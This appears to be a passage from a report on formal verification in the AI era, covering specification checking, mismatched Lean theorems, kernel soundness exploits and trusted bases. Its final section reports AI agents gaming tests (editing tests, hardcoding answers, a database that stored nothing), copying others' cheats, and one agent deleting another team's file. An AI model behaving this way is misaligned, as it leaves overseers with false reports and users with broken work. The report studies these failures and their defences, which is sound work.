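| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless changes and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
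| Claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Hiding the request from the translator seems to help. When the researchers let the translator see the request, the share of incorrect pairs that the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. This fits the suspicion that a translator that has seen the request tends to repeat it.

Most of claimcheck's advantage over the single model with the list comes from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck caught fewer errors than the single model, 88.4% compared with 95.9%. A user worried mainly about false acceptances would have done better there with the single model, despite its lower overall score.

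In Dafny, claimcheck rejected 94.5% of the incorrect pairs and accepted 91.7% of the correct ones. Suppose a team has 1,000 specifications and a tenth are wrong. Amster and colleagues report that a manual review of the vericoding benchmark found about that share too weak. At these rates, claimcheck would flag about 95 of the 100 wrong specifications and 75 of the 900 right ones. People would read 170 specifications instead of 1,000, and five or six wrong ones would get through. However, real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones. In the Isabelle examples, 92% of the incorrect statements are simply the opposite of the correct one.

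The benefit of the two-step method also depends on the judge. In a version that also shows the judge the specification, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained up to 27.5 points over a single call without the list. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 92.2 and 95.6 in a single call with the list, and the second step changed this by less than a point, so stronger models may not need the separation. Hiding the specification worked better for the researchers' main judge, but they didn't try it on the other judges.

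Evidence from other studies is mixed. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study of mathematical statements in which translating back into English did worse than direct comparison. They also cite Verus-SpecGym, a benchmark on which a model judging specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones that were found by running them. When a specification can be run and the right answers are available, testing it is safer than comparing texts. Comparing texts is most useful for specifications that can't be run, and for finding conditions that nobody thought to test.

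### Theorems that differ from their papers

Mathematicians now face the same problem, because AI systems produce more formal proofs than anyone can read. A formal proof proves only the theorem stated in the file, which may not be the theorem in the accompanying paper.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean files. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, reports that about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code (about 13%) have files that don't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

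The 38 files show that a reader can't assume Lean has checked a paper's main theorem just because the paper comes with a Lean proof. They aren't evidence that the papers are wrong or that OpenAI misrepresented the files. OpenAI never claimed that every file contained the main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it published the papers before some of the formal versions were finished.

A file can also contain a wrong statement of the right theorem. Buzzard gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, though the error is easy to miss. Nobody will ever prove the statement in Lean, so the mistake will be discovered.

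A mistake that makes the statement weaker is more dangerous. If the author added a condition that no numbers can meet, such as requiring both a > 0 and a < 0, a proof would take one line and use no number theory.

This difference helps in judging long formal statements. In November 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Understanding the formal statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If the theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list, leaving one out would make it false and unprovable. Adding something that doesn't belong would weaken the theorem, and a proof could still succeed.

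Statements are much easier to check when they use definitions that experts have already reviewed. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region that earlier proofs couldn't exclude. The paper has 199 pages, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that its formal statement has just nine lines and uses the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. They conclude that this leaves little room for manipulation. *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (Novaknown, 2026) points out that the later proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which runs to 17.4 million lines, also uses a Mathlib definition that people had reviewed before the proof existed.

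Programmers can follow the same practice by settling the statement before any person or model starts on the proof. On a Lean discussion forum, Rute (2025) recommends "challenge files", which contain the theorem with its proof left blank. A tool then confirms that the finished proof is for that exact theorem. This prevents the statement from changing while the proof is written, but Rute warns that the challenge file may contain the wrong statement.

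### Who should check the specification

Hillel Wayne, an expert in the specification language TLA+, argues in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026) that models help experts more than beginners. He describes an AI-written specification for a system that imports data. It defined an import as permitted if the data was signed or the policy allowed unsigned data. It then "checked" that importing unsigned data was not permitted when the policy didn't allow it. This follows from the definition, so the check would succeed for any system. The specification also contained an error that kept it from running, which suggests that nobody had tried it.

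Wayne finds that models tend to choose obvious properties like this one, while the more valuable properties concern failures that develop over several steps. An expert can recognise the difference and ask for a better property. Wayne also warned that his article might be out of date by June, and models do look better in newer results. In mathematics, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts an AI translation of 26 textbooks, which was full of errors in May 2026, with work by Anthropic and Axiom that satisfied independent experts that autumn.

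Good specifications also matter more now that proofs have become easier. In May 2026, the best model that Xie and colleagues tested wrote acceptable specifications for 57.16% of the VeriContest problems but proofs for only 13.82%. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove solutions to every problem, in Lean instead of Verus (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026).

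The project required rewriting 1,007 specifications in another form, which makes it a useful test of large-scale checking. Software translated 768 of them and AI agents translated the other 239. Checks against the benchmark's right and wrong answers confirmed 658 translations. Of the remaining 349, the researchers had an AI agent compare 169 with the originals, tested two in another way, and sampled 40 of the last 178. They found no specification that was wrong or weaker than the original.

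That is encouraging, but nobody individually reviewed 138 of the translations. The sample consisted of 20 specifications from each of two groups, and finding no errors among 20 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14% in that group. The agent also compared each translation with the Verus original, not with the English problem, so a faithful translation would repeat any gap in the original.

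Human reviewers also miss errors. The experts who reviewed VeriContest missed at least 60 incomplete postconditions, and few people could keep 5,600 lines of group theory in mind while looking for an error in one definition. Models don't get tired, and running a postcondition on thousands of wrong answers takes little human time. It therefore makes sense to use software and models for the first round of checks, and to have an expert read the formal text when it is short and a mistake would be serious, as with a rule about who receives admin tokens.

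A model can compare a specification only with what people have told it. The request "return the maximum", for example, doesn't cover empty lists. A specification might exclude them through a precondition, or require the program to return 0 or report an error. All three fit the request, so a model that compares the texts has no grounds for choosing between them. Some tools that Amster and colleagues describe show the user examples on which two readings differ and let the user choose which behaviour to accept. Someone who has never used Verus can still decide what should happen with an empty list, though they often won't have thought about it before being asked.

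## What a passed check depends on

An answer can pass a check against a correct specification and still be wrong, because the checker may have a bug or the computer may not run the program the way the proof assumes. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a passed check to show that the answer meets the specification.

Suppose somebody writes a sorting program in Lean, proves it correct and runs it on a server. Anyone who relies on the sorted lists depends on six layers:

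| Layer | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| The checker's code | Lean accepts only proofs that follow its rules |
| The logic and its axioms | The rules don't allow a proof of a false statement |
| The definitions | "Sorted" and "permutation" mean in the file what they mean to the user |
| The compiler | The compiled program does what the source code says |
| The model of the machine | The processor and memory behave as the proof assumes |
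| The surrounding software | The code that reads the list and passes on the result doesn't change either |

### Bugs in proof checkers

In Lean, a single component called the kernel accepts or rejects every proof. The rest of the system and the AI model that wrote the proof can have bugs, because the kernel checks the finished proof. A bug in the kernel is more serious. If it lets through a single proof of a contradiction, anyone can use that contradiction to prove any statement. Logicians call this kind of bug a soundness bug.

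On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, but Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a fault in Lean's kernel.

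The fault was in how Lean's kernel checked definitions of data types that take parameters. When one such type appeared inside another, the kernel generated an auxiliary definition that omitted any parameter no piece of data used, so it never checked those parameters. A nonsensical parameter among them was enough to prove a contradiction. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report.

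The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust. Nanoda did check the parameters, but the week-old version that Kumar used had an unrelated bug, which its developer had since fixed. The proof contained an expression in a place that Lean's kernel didn't check, written in a form that the old nanoda accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

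Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the exploit also worked against comparator, a tool for validating proofs from untrusted sources. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and which came to light a few days earlier. It was less serious because an attacker had to run code in the same process as the kernel, where more direct attacks were already possible.

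Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche*, an account of his work on Lean checkers, that such bugs were rare until AI models became good at finding them. Other proof assistants have them too. Early in 2026, Agda's issue tracker listed 83 reports of proofs of "false", nine of them still open.

An ordinary Lean user was unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug by accident. Lean's normal interface catches the bad parameter, so the exploit had to send its definition directly to the kernel. The danger comes mainly from people or models trying to get past the check. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this in Lean without being asked.

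### The logic and the definitions

A kernel that follows its rules perfectly is no help if the rules allow a contradiction. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls the best-known case, which Bertrand Russell discovered in 1901. The set of all sets that don't contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it didn't.

Russell's remedy was type theory, which makes such a set impossible to write down. Lean's logic is a modern descendant of it, but type theories can also be inconsistent. In 1971, Per Martin-Löf proposed one with a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it.

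Nobody has found a contradiction in Lean's logic. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into a type theory of the same family. The paper also translates a version of that type theory back into set theory, which requires extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the type theory would therefore imply one in set theory with those axioms, and mathematicians have worked with set theory for more than a century without finding one.

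Users can also add their own axioms, and a false one would make every proof that uses it worthless. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Ordinary mathematics uses up to three standard ones, such as the axiom of choice, so a reader only has to look for unfamiliar names. The list can change even when the written proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a check of the 26 Lean files behind one small website. Under a new release, Lean listed the axiom of choice for eight theorems that the site's pages said didn't need it. In the example the site traces, the new release had found a different proof of a routine fact about whole numbers. This was harmless, but someone comparing lists needs to know which release produced each one.

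A failed proof about correct code often reveals an error in a definition, but only if somebody runs the proof. Symbolic Software (2026) reports a case in which nobody did. In the cryptography library libcrux, the formal specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, had contained an error since its first version in August 2024. The build settings made the verifier accept the relevant proof without checking it, while the project's status page listed the component as verified. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the library's developers, but anyone can inspect the build settings.

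### Compilers, machines and surrounding software

Lean normally checks a calculation by applying logical rules step by step. For long calculations, users can instead tell it to compile the code, run it and accept the result, which is much faster but requires trusting the compiler too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows what can go wrong.

The security company's researchers found a fault in a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. When asked for one byte at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original. For the text "a truly marvelous proof", the researchers used the logical definition to prove that the result was empty and the compiled code to prove that it wasn't. From that contradiction they derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel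 had no bug, and the list of axioms included an extra entry for the compiled calculation, which revealed the trick.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared the results. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its translation preserves a program's behaviour. They found no errors in CompCert's verified optimisations, although they found optimisation errors in every other compiler. The wrong code CompCert produced came from parts that the proof didn't cover. After its developers fixed these errors, about six CPU-years of testing found no more wrong code.

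CompCert also had a flaw in its model of the machine. A PowerPC processor has an instruction for reserving memory that stores the amount as a signed 16-bit number, but CompCert's formal description of the processor omitted this limit. For some programs, the compiler therefore produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes, which doesn't fit. The proof was valid for the processor as described, which differed from the real one. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected the instruction, so the flaw did no damage.

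In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read and tested the code of three verified systems that spread data or computation over several servers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each protocol to the network and the disk, and the others were in specifications and verification tools. None were in the verified protocols. In one system, a message that arrived twice could leave the data inconsistent, because the proof assumed that the unverified layer would never deliver duplicates.

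Software that AI agents write and verify has the same weak points. Ten agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original for any file under 1 gigabyte. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed the proofs and documentation and had a Claude agent attack the code. 16 fuzzers ran it nearly 106 million times in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they exposed two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover.

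The first bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. This sum wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and then tries to read a huge amount of data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file that lists the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes triggers the bug. The second bug was in lean-zip itself, in the code that opens ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. This code uses the size listed in the archive without checking it, so a false size can exhaust the computer's memory and crash the program.

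### Ways to make the trusted base more reliable

The oldest protection is to keep the kernel small. In the 1970s, Robin Milner designed a programming language in which only a handful of functions, one for each rule of logic, can create an object of type "theorem". Any other code has to call those functions to create a theorem, so a bug elsewhere can't produce a false one. The system checks each step as it happens, so it doesn't need to store the proof.

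Lean stores complete proofs so that other programs can check them again. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, considers this a poor tradeoff because systems that store proofs tend to put more into the kernel, which makes bugs more likely, and because the proofs take up a lot of memory. The kernel and an independent checker had both accepted the invalid Collatz disproof, and Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed.

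Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence that a second kernel can catch errors in the first. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to search the Lean kernel, and nanoda caught all of the additional mistakes the model found. Because these mistakes came from a deliberate search, they don't show how often a second kernel would catch errors in ordinary use. Still, the Collatz exploit needed two different bugs at once, and an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it.

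Rechecking helps most when the checkers are independent. Lean4lean, another kernel, had the same bug as the official one because its developer had copied that part of the design. An attacker who knows which checkers people will use can also look for a proof that gets past all of them. Adding more checkers makes this harder, though each could have an undiscovered bug. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Kernel Arena, a public collection.

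Breitner therefore wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. He first tried making the checker justify each of its steps in a simpler logic based on sets, in effect producing a certificate for every proof it accepted. This version handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, so he turned to proving the checker itself correct.

The result is con-leche, which Claude wrote and verified under his supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that whatever con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so it can't contain a contradiction unless set theory does. As with the verified checkers for graph algorithms, the proof adds no running time to the checker. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about a third fewer instructions than the official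 kernel.

The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, which makes the argument slightly circular. A soundness bug in that kernel could in theory have let a faulty proof through, but the known bugs took deliberate effort to exploit. A more practical concern is that Lean's compiler or runtime could make con-leche misbehave, as the runtime did with lean-zip. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to occur in Rust's as well, so if a proof passes both checkers, it is very unlikely that it passed because of a compiler fault.

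Lean now includes both programs, and a single command checks a project with all of Lean's kernels. De Moura warns that the current method won't scale to the largest projects. One existing proof has more than 50 million lines, and Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion lines.

None of these kernels can check whether a description of a processor or a network is accurate, because that depends on how the real one behaves. People can test the description instead, by running the same instructions on a real processor and on its formal description and comparing the results, or by testing a server with duplicated, lost and oversized messages. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that tests the assumptions at the edge of verified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Such tests cover only the cases that somebody tries, so they can't give this part of the trusted base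 the certainty of a proof.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, there was no paper to read with it, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Their volunteers had checked it as follows:

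1. They put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that uses nothing but Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines and exported the proof as raw data. They all got the same file.
3. Two independent tools compared the exported theorem with the statement and confirmed that they were identical.
4. Several checkers went through the exported proof and accepted it. Because the file contains only data, malicious code in the original could not interfere.

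The communities name Lean's official kernel, con-leche and con-ron among the checkers. They also mention several from other developers, in different programming languages, but give no total. Novaknown puts the total at six.

Relying on the result doesn't require reading any of the proof, but somebody has to read the statement. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

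Here s is any complex number and ζ is the Riemann zeta function. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined.

A careful reader will also want to know that Mathlib's ζ is the right function. Its definition goes through several more general functions and is hard to recognise. But Mathlib also contains proofs that ζ(s) equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that ζ is differentiable everywhere except at 1. These two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1, so a mathematician can confirm the definition by reading two short theorems. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the formal statement to Mathlib well before Alpöge's proof.

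Few statements are this convenient. Xena mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. Alpöge's release also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions. The communities' certificate is for the original hypothesis, so anyone who relies on the generalised version needs to read its statement too.

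Few people can repeat the checks. When Kevin Buzzard tried to compile the 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Most readers of the Riemann proof will therefore rely on reports from people who ran the checkers. With dozens of people obtaining the same file, a mistaken or dishonest report is not much of a worry.

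Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, told NPR that he was more confident in this proof than in any other he had encountered, even though nobody understands it. His confidence is reasonable, because the theorem could be false only if set theory were inconsistent or if every checker wrongly accepted the same proof, including two that use an algorithm proved correct. The checks don't show why the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians will need much longer to work that out.

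### What "formally verified" covers

The statement about the zeta function fits on one line, and experts had examined it in advance. Most software that developers call "formally verified" has a longer specification that experts did not examine in advance. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop using the phrase on its own and say which properties of which program have been proved.

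Keles points out that a bug report is easy for a person to confirm because it comes with an input that makes the program fail. A claim of verification covers every input and depends on definitions, models and tools that are hard to review. An error in any of them can invalidate the claim. Before AI, verification took years, and researchers' reputations and peer review gave some assurance that the theorem was worth proving. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, to far more than reviewers can examine.

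Proofs about compiled code, such as those by Anthropic and Theorem, remove the compiler from the trusted base. Keles considers the compiler a small part of the problem, because the descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program still have to be trusted. If the theorem includes another layer, users no longer have to trust that layer blindly, but someone has to describe it formally and people have to review the description. At some point, reviewing the description takes as much work as reviewing the program would have.

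But a small, explicitly listed trusted base is still a considerable improvement on trusting everything. In CompCert and the three distributed systems, the researchers found their bugs outside the verified parts. Testers can therefore concentrate on a small share of the code, and a user who reads the list knows which risks remain. The evidence from lean-zip is weaker than it looks, because the fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs. The fuzzing results are therefore little evidence of whether the library's proofs prevented wrong output.

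A description of lean-zip in the form Keles recommends might read: "For files under 1 gigabyte, decompressing a compressed file returns the original, provided that Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime are correct. Nothing has been proved about opening archives." Someone who read that before downloading the library would have known to test the runtime and the archive code, where both bugs were.

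## Programs optimised to pass the check

Most programming mistakes have nothing to do with the check that is supposed to catch them. A programmer who writes a sorting program and forgets that a list can contain repeats makes that mistake whatever lists the tester plans to try. But when an AI agent revises its code until the tests pass, the tests determine which version it keeps. That version may sort correctly, or it may just contain the expected answers for the ten lists in the test file. A search for code that passes can easily produce the second kind of program, which nobody would write by accident.

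When a program optimised to pass a check does so without doing the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking or cheating. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, stress that this requires neither deception nor an intention to evade the check. In their example, a cleaning robot that earns points for the dust it collects may tip the dust out and sweep it up again, because that scores higher.

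### The share of accepted answers that are wrong

Suppose a model gives a right answer with probability p, and a wrong answer that the check accepts with probability q. If the check accepts every right answer, it accepts p + q of all answers, and the share of those that are wrong is

q/(p + q).

With p = 0.30 and q = 0.01, the check accepts 300 correct answers and 10 wrong ones out of every 1,000, so about 3% of accepted answers are wrong. If training raises p to 0.60 and q to 0.20, the check accepts 600 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, so 25% of accepted answers are wrong. The model now produces twice as many correct answers, but an accepted answer is nearly eight times as likely to be wrong. A developer who tracks only the acceptance rate sees it rise from 31% to 80% and can't tell that accepted answers have become less reliable.

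If the task is impossible, the probability p that a try is correct is 0, so every accepted answer is wrong. Retrying then does harm, because each try is another chance to accept a wrong answer. If the check accepts a wrong answer with probability q = 0.01, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Users often don't know whether a task is possible. Suppose half of their tasks are impossible. On the other half, each attempt has a 30% chance of being correct and accepted. On every task, each attempt has a 1% chance of being wrong but accepted. If the check accepts the first attempt, the answer is wrong about 6% of the time. If it accepts the eleventh after ten rejections, the answer is wrong about 56% of the time, because the rejections make it more likely that the task is impossible. If an agent reports only the accepted attempt, users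 can't see the earlier rejections.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured both quantities for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the exercises honestly only 26.1% of the time. So p is 0.261 and q is 0.154, and 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found far less cheating, including one that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis had every run audited individually, which may explain part of the difference.

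### Training on a verifier's verdicts

Developers now train many models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The verifier here is any program that scores an answer, which might run a set of tests, compare a number with the known result or call a proof checker. Training repeats three steps over a large collection of problems:

1. The model produces several answers to a problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't.
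3. The training procedure adjusts the model so that answers like the rewarded ones become more likely.

A wrong answer that the verifier accepts earns the same reward as a right one. When the model can already solve a problem, most rewarded answers are right, so training mainly strengthens good methods. If the problem is too hard for the model, only wrong answers that the verifier accepts earn a reward. A trick that fools the verifier on many problems is also rewarded more often than a solution that works on one. Training on hard problems can therefore teach the model to exploit the verifier's errors, even if the verifier rarely makes a mistake on the untrained model's answers.

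The gap between reward and true performance is usually difficult to observe during training, because nobody knows the true score of each answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses tasks whose rules are executable code, so an exact verifier can score every answer. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters against seven weakened verifiers, each with a fault in one stage of the scoring, and measured its true score with the exact verifier. Training against one of the lenient verifiers produced a lower true score than training on exact rewards in every repetition, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. Training against a second lenient verifier, built differently, lowered the true score even more. The model was small and the tasks were unusually easy to score, but the experiment measured the gap directly, while most studies have to infer it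 afterwards.

### Measured rates of cheating

Impossible tasks are a convenient way to measure q, because no program that follows the task description can pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests so that they contradicted the description. For example, the description might ask for a function that checks whether a number is prime, while a test requires it to return false for 7. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected result, and in the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

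GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve repairing large existing projects, and 54% of the conflicting ones. On short contest problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others left them alone and wrote code that handled the tested inputs differently from all other inputs. The models are more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the gap between the two benchmarks suggests that a low rate on small problems may not carry over to large projects.

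In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of newer models. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The table combines the tracker's figures with those in two news reports, Faisal's and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

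| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition covers fooling a check, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

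The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on how often an agent succeeds honestly as well as how often it cheats. Suppose an agent cheats successfully in 4% of runs. If it completes another 80% honestly, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the tasks are so hard that it completes only 10% honestly, the share is about 29%. A company that gives very hard tasks to an agent that rarely cheats may therefore accept a larger share of wrong answers than one that gives easy tasks to an agent that cheats more often.

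The counts also depend on who looks for cheating and how. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found attempts to cheat in 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on its cybersecurity tests and 7.8% of Claude Mythos Preview's, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute used a language model to read the records of each run, and it calls its figures lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This method is more reliable for the planted shortcuts but can't detect the use of any others.

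Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected, so a checker that catches a cheat but leaves it in a shared record can still raise q for the next agent.

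### The database that stored nothing

Krentsel and colleagues describe a coding agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves each value under a name (the key) and returns it on request. The agent's version passed every correctness test and ran about six times as fast, but it gained this speed by not saving the values. The benchmark generated its test values from a starting number, called a seed, so the program kept the seed and regenerated each value when the benchmark read it. The program would have lost any data that did not come from the seed, such as a customer's address.

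Two things went wrong. The written requirements didn't state that the database must keep whatever values its users supply. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to write this down, and few people would. They call this a requirement gap, between what people want and what they write down. The test data was also more predictable than real data. They call this a model gap, between the conditions that the check assumes and those in the real world.

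Such gaps usually do little harm in ordinary testing because programmers rarely have a reason to build a database that doesn't keep its data. But the agent's task was to increase speed, and saving data takes time. The agent can make the program faster by removing any work that the check doesn't require, so optimising for speed tends to remove behaviour that nobody thought to specify.

### Defences

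The easiest defence is to change the instructions. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The strictest told the model to stop and explain any faulty test, and it reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. For another OpenAI model, o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Strict instructions made much less difference on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time, compared with 66% under a looser prompt. Kouremetis found that explicit prohibitions and threats of failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% on average, but cheating increased in four models.

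Giving the model an acceptable way to fail worked better in some cases. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Any answer to an impossible task is wrong, so the option to report failure matters most where p is lowest.

Unlike instructions, access restrictions don't depend on the model's cooperation. Making the tests read-only stopped models from changing them without hurting their performance on the normal tasks. This helped most with models such as Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing tests, but a model that can read a test can still write code to suit it. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, which was nearly inevitable because a model can hardly satisfy an absurd test it has never seen. It also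 made the models worse at the normal tasks, where test results help them find honest mistakes.

A held-out check is a compromise. The agent sees some of the tests while it works, and a second set that it never sees decides whether to accept the result. Let h be the chance that a wrong answer which passes the visible tests also passes the hidden ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong becomes

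qh/(p + qh).

Suppose 60% of programs are correct (p = 0.60), 20% are wrong but pass the visible tests (q = 0.20), and a tenth of those wrong programs also pass the hidden tests (h = 0.1). Adding the hidden tests then reduces the share of accepted programs that are wrong from 25% to about 3%. But if both sets of tests share the same blind spot, h is 1 and the hidden set adds nothing. A hidden copy of the key-value benchmark with a different seed would have had this weakness if the agent's program could still regenerate the values. Hidden tests also become less useful if the agent learns the result each time and tries again, because they then guide its search just as the visible tests do. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recommends keeping some cases out of the development loop for this reason.

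Stronger postconditions address the cause of the problem because fewer wrong answers satisfy them. Datadog, a monitoring software company, had an agent build a server compatible with the Redis database. The first version passed its tests but got many details wrong. The engineers then ran a simple table of keys and values alongside the server and compared the responses after every operation, which caught the basic errors. To catch errors that depend on timing, they had to add simulations with deliberate faults. Comparing every response is a much stronger check than testing a few, but exposing the key-value store that regenerated its values would also have required unpredictable test values, because the regenerated values were correct.

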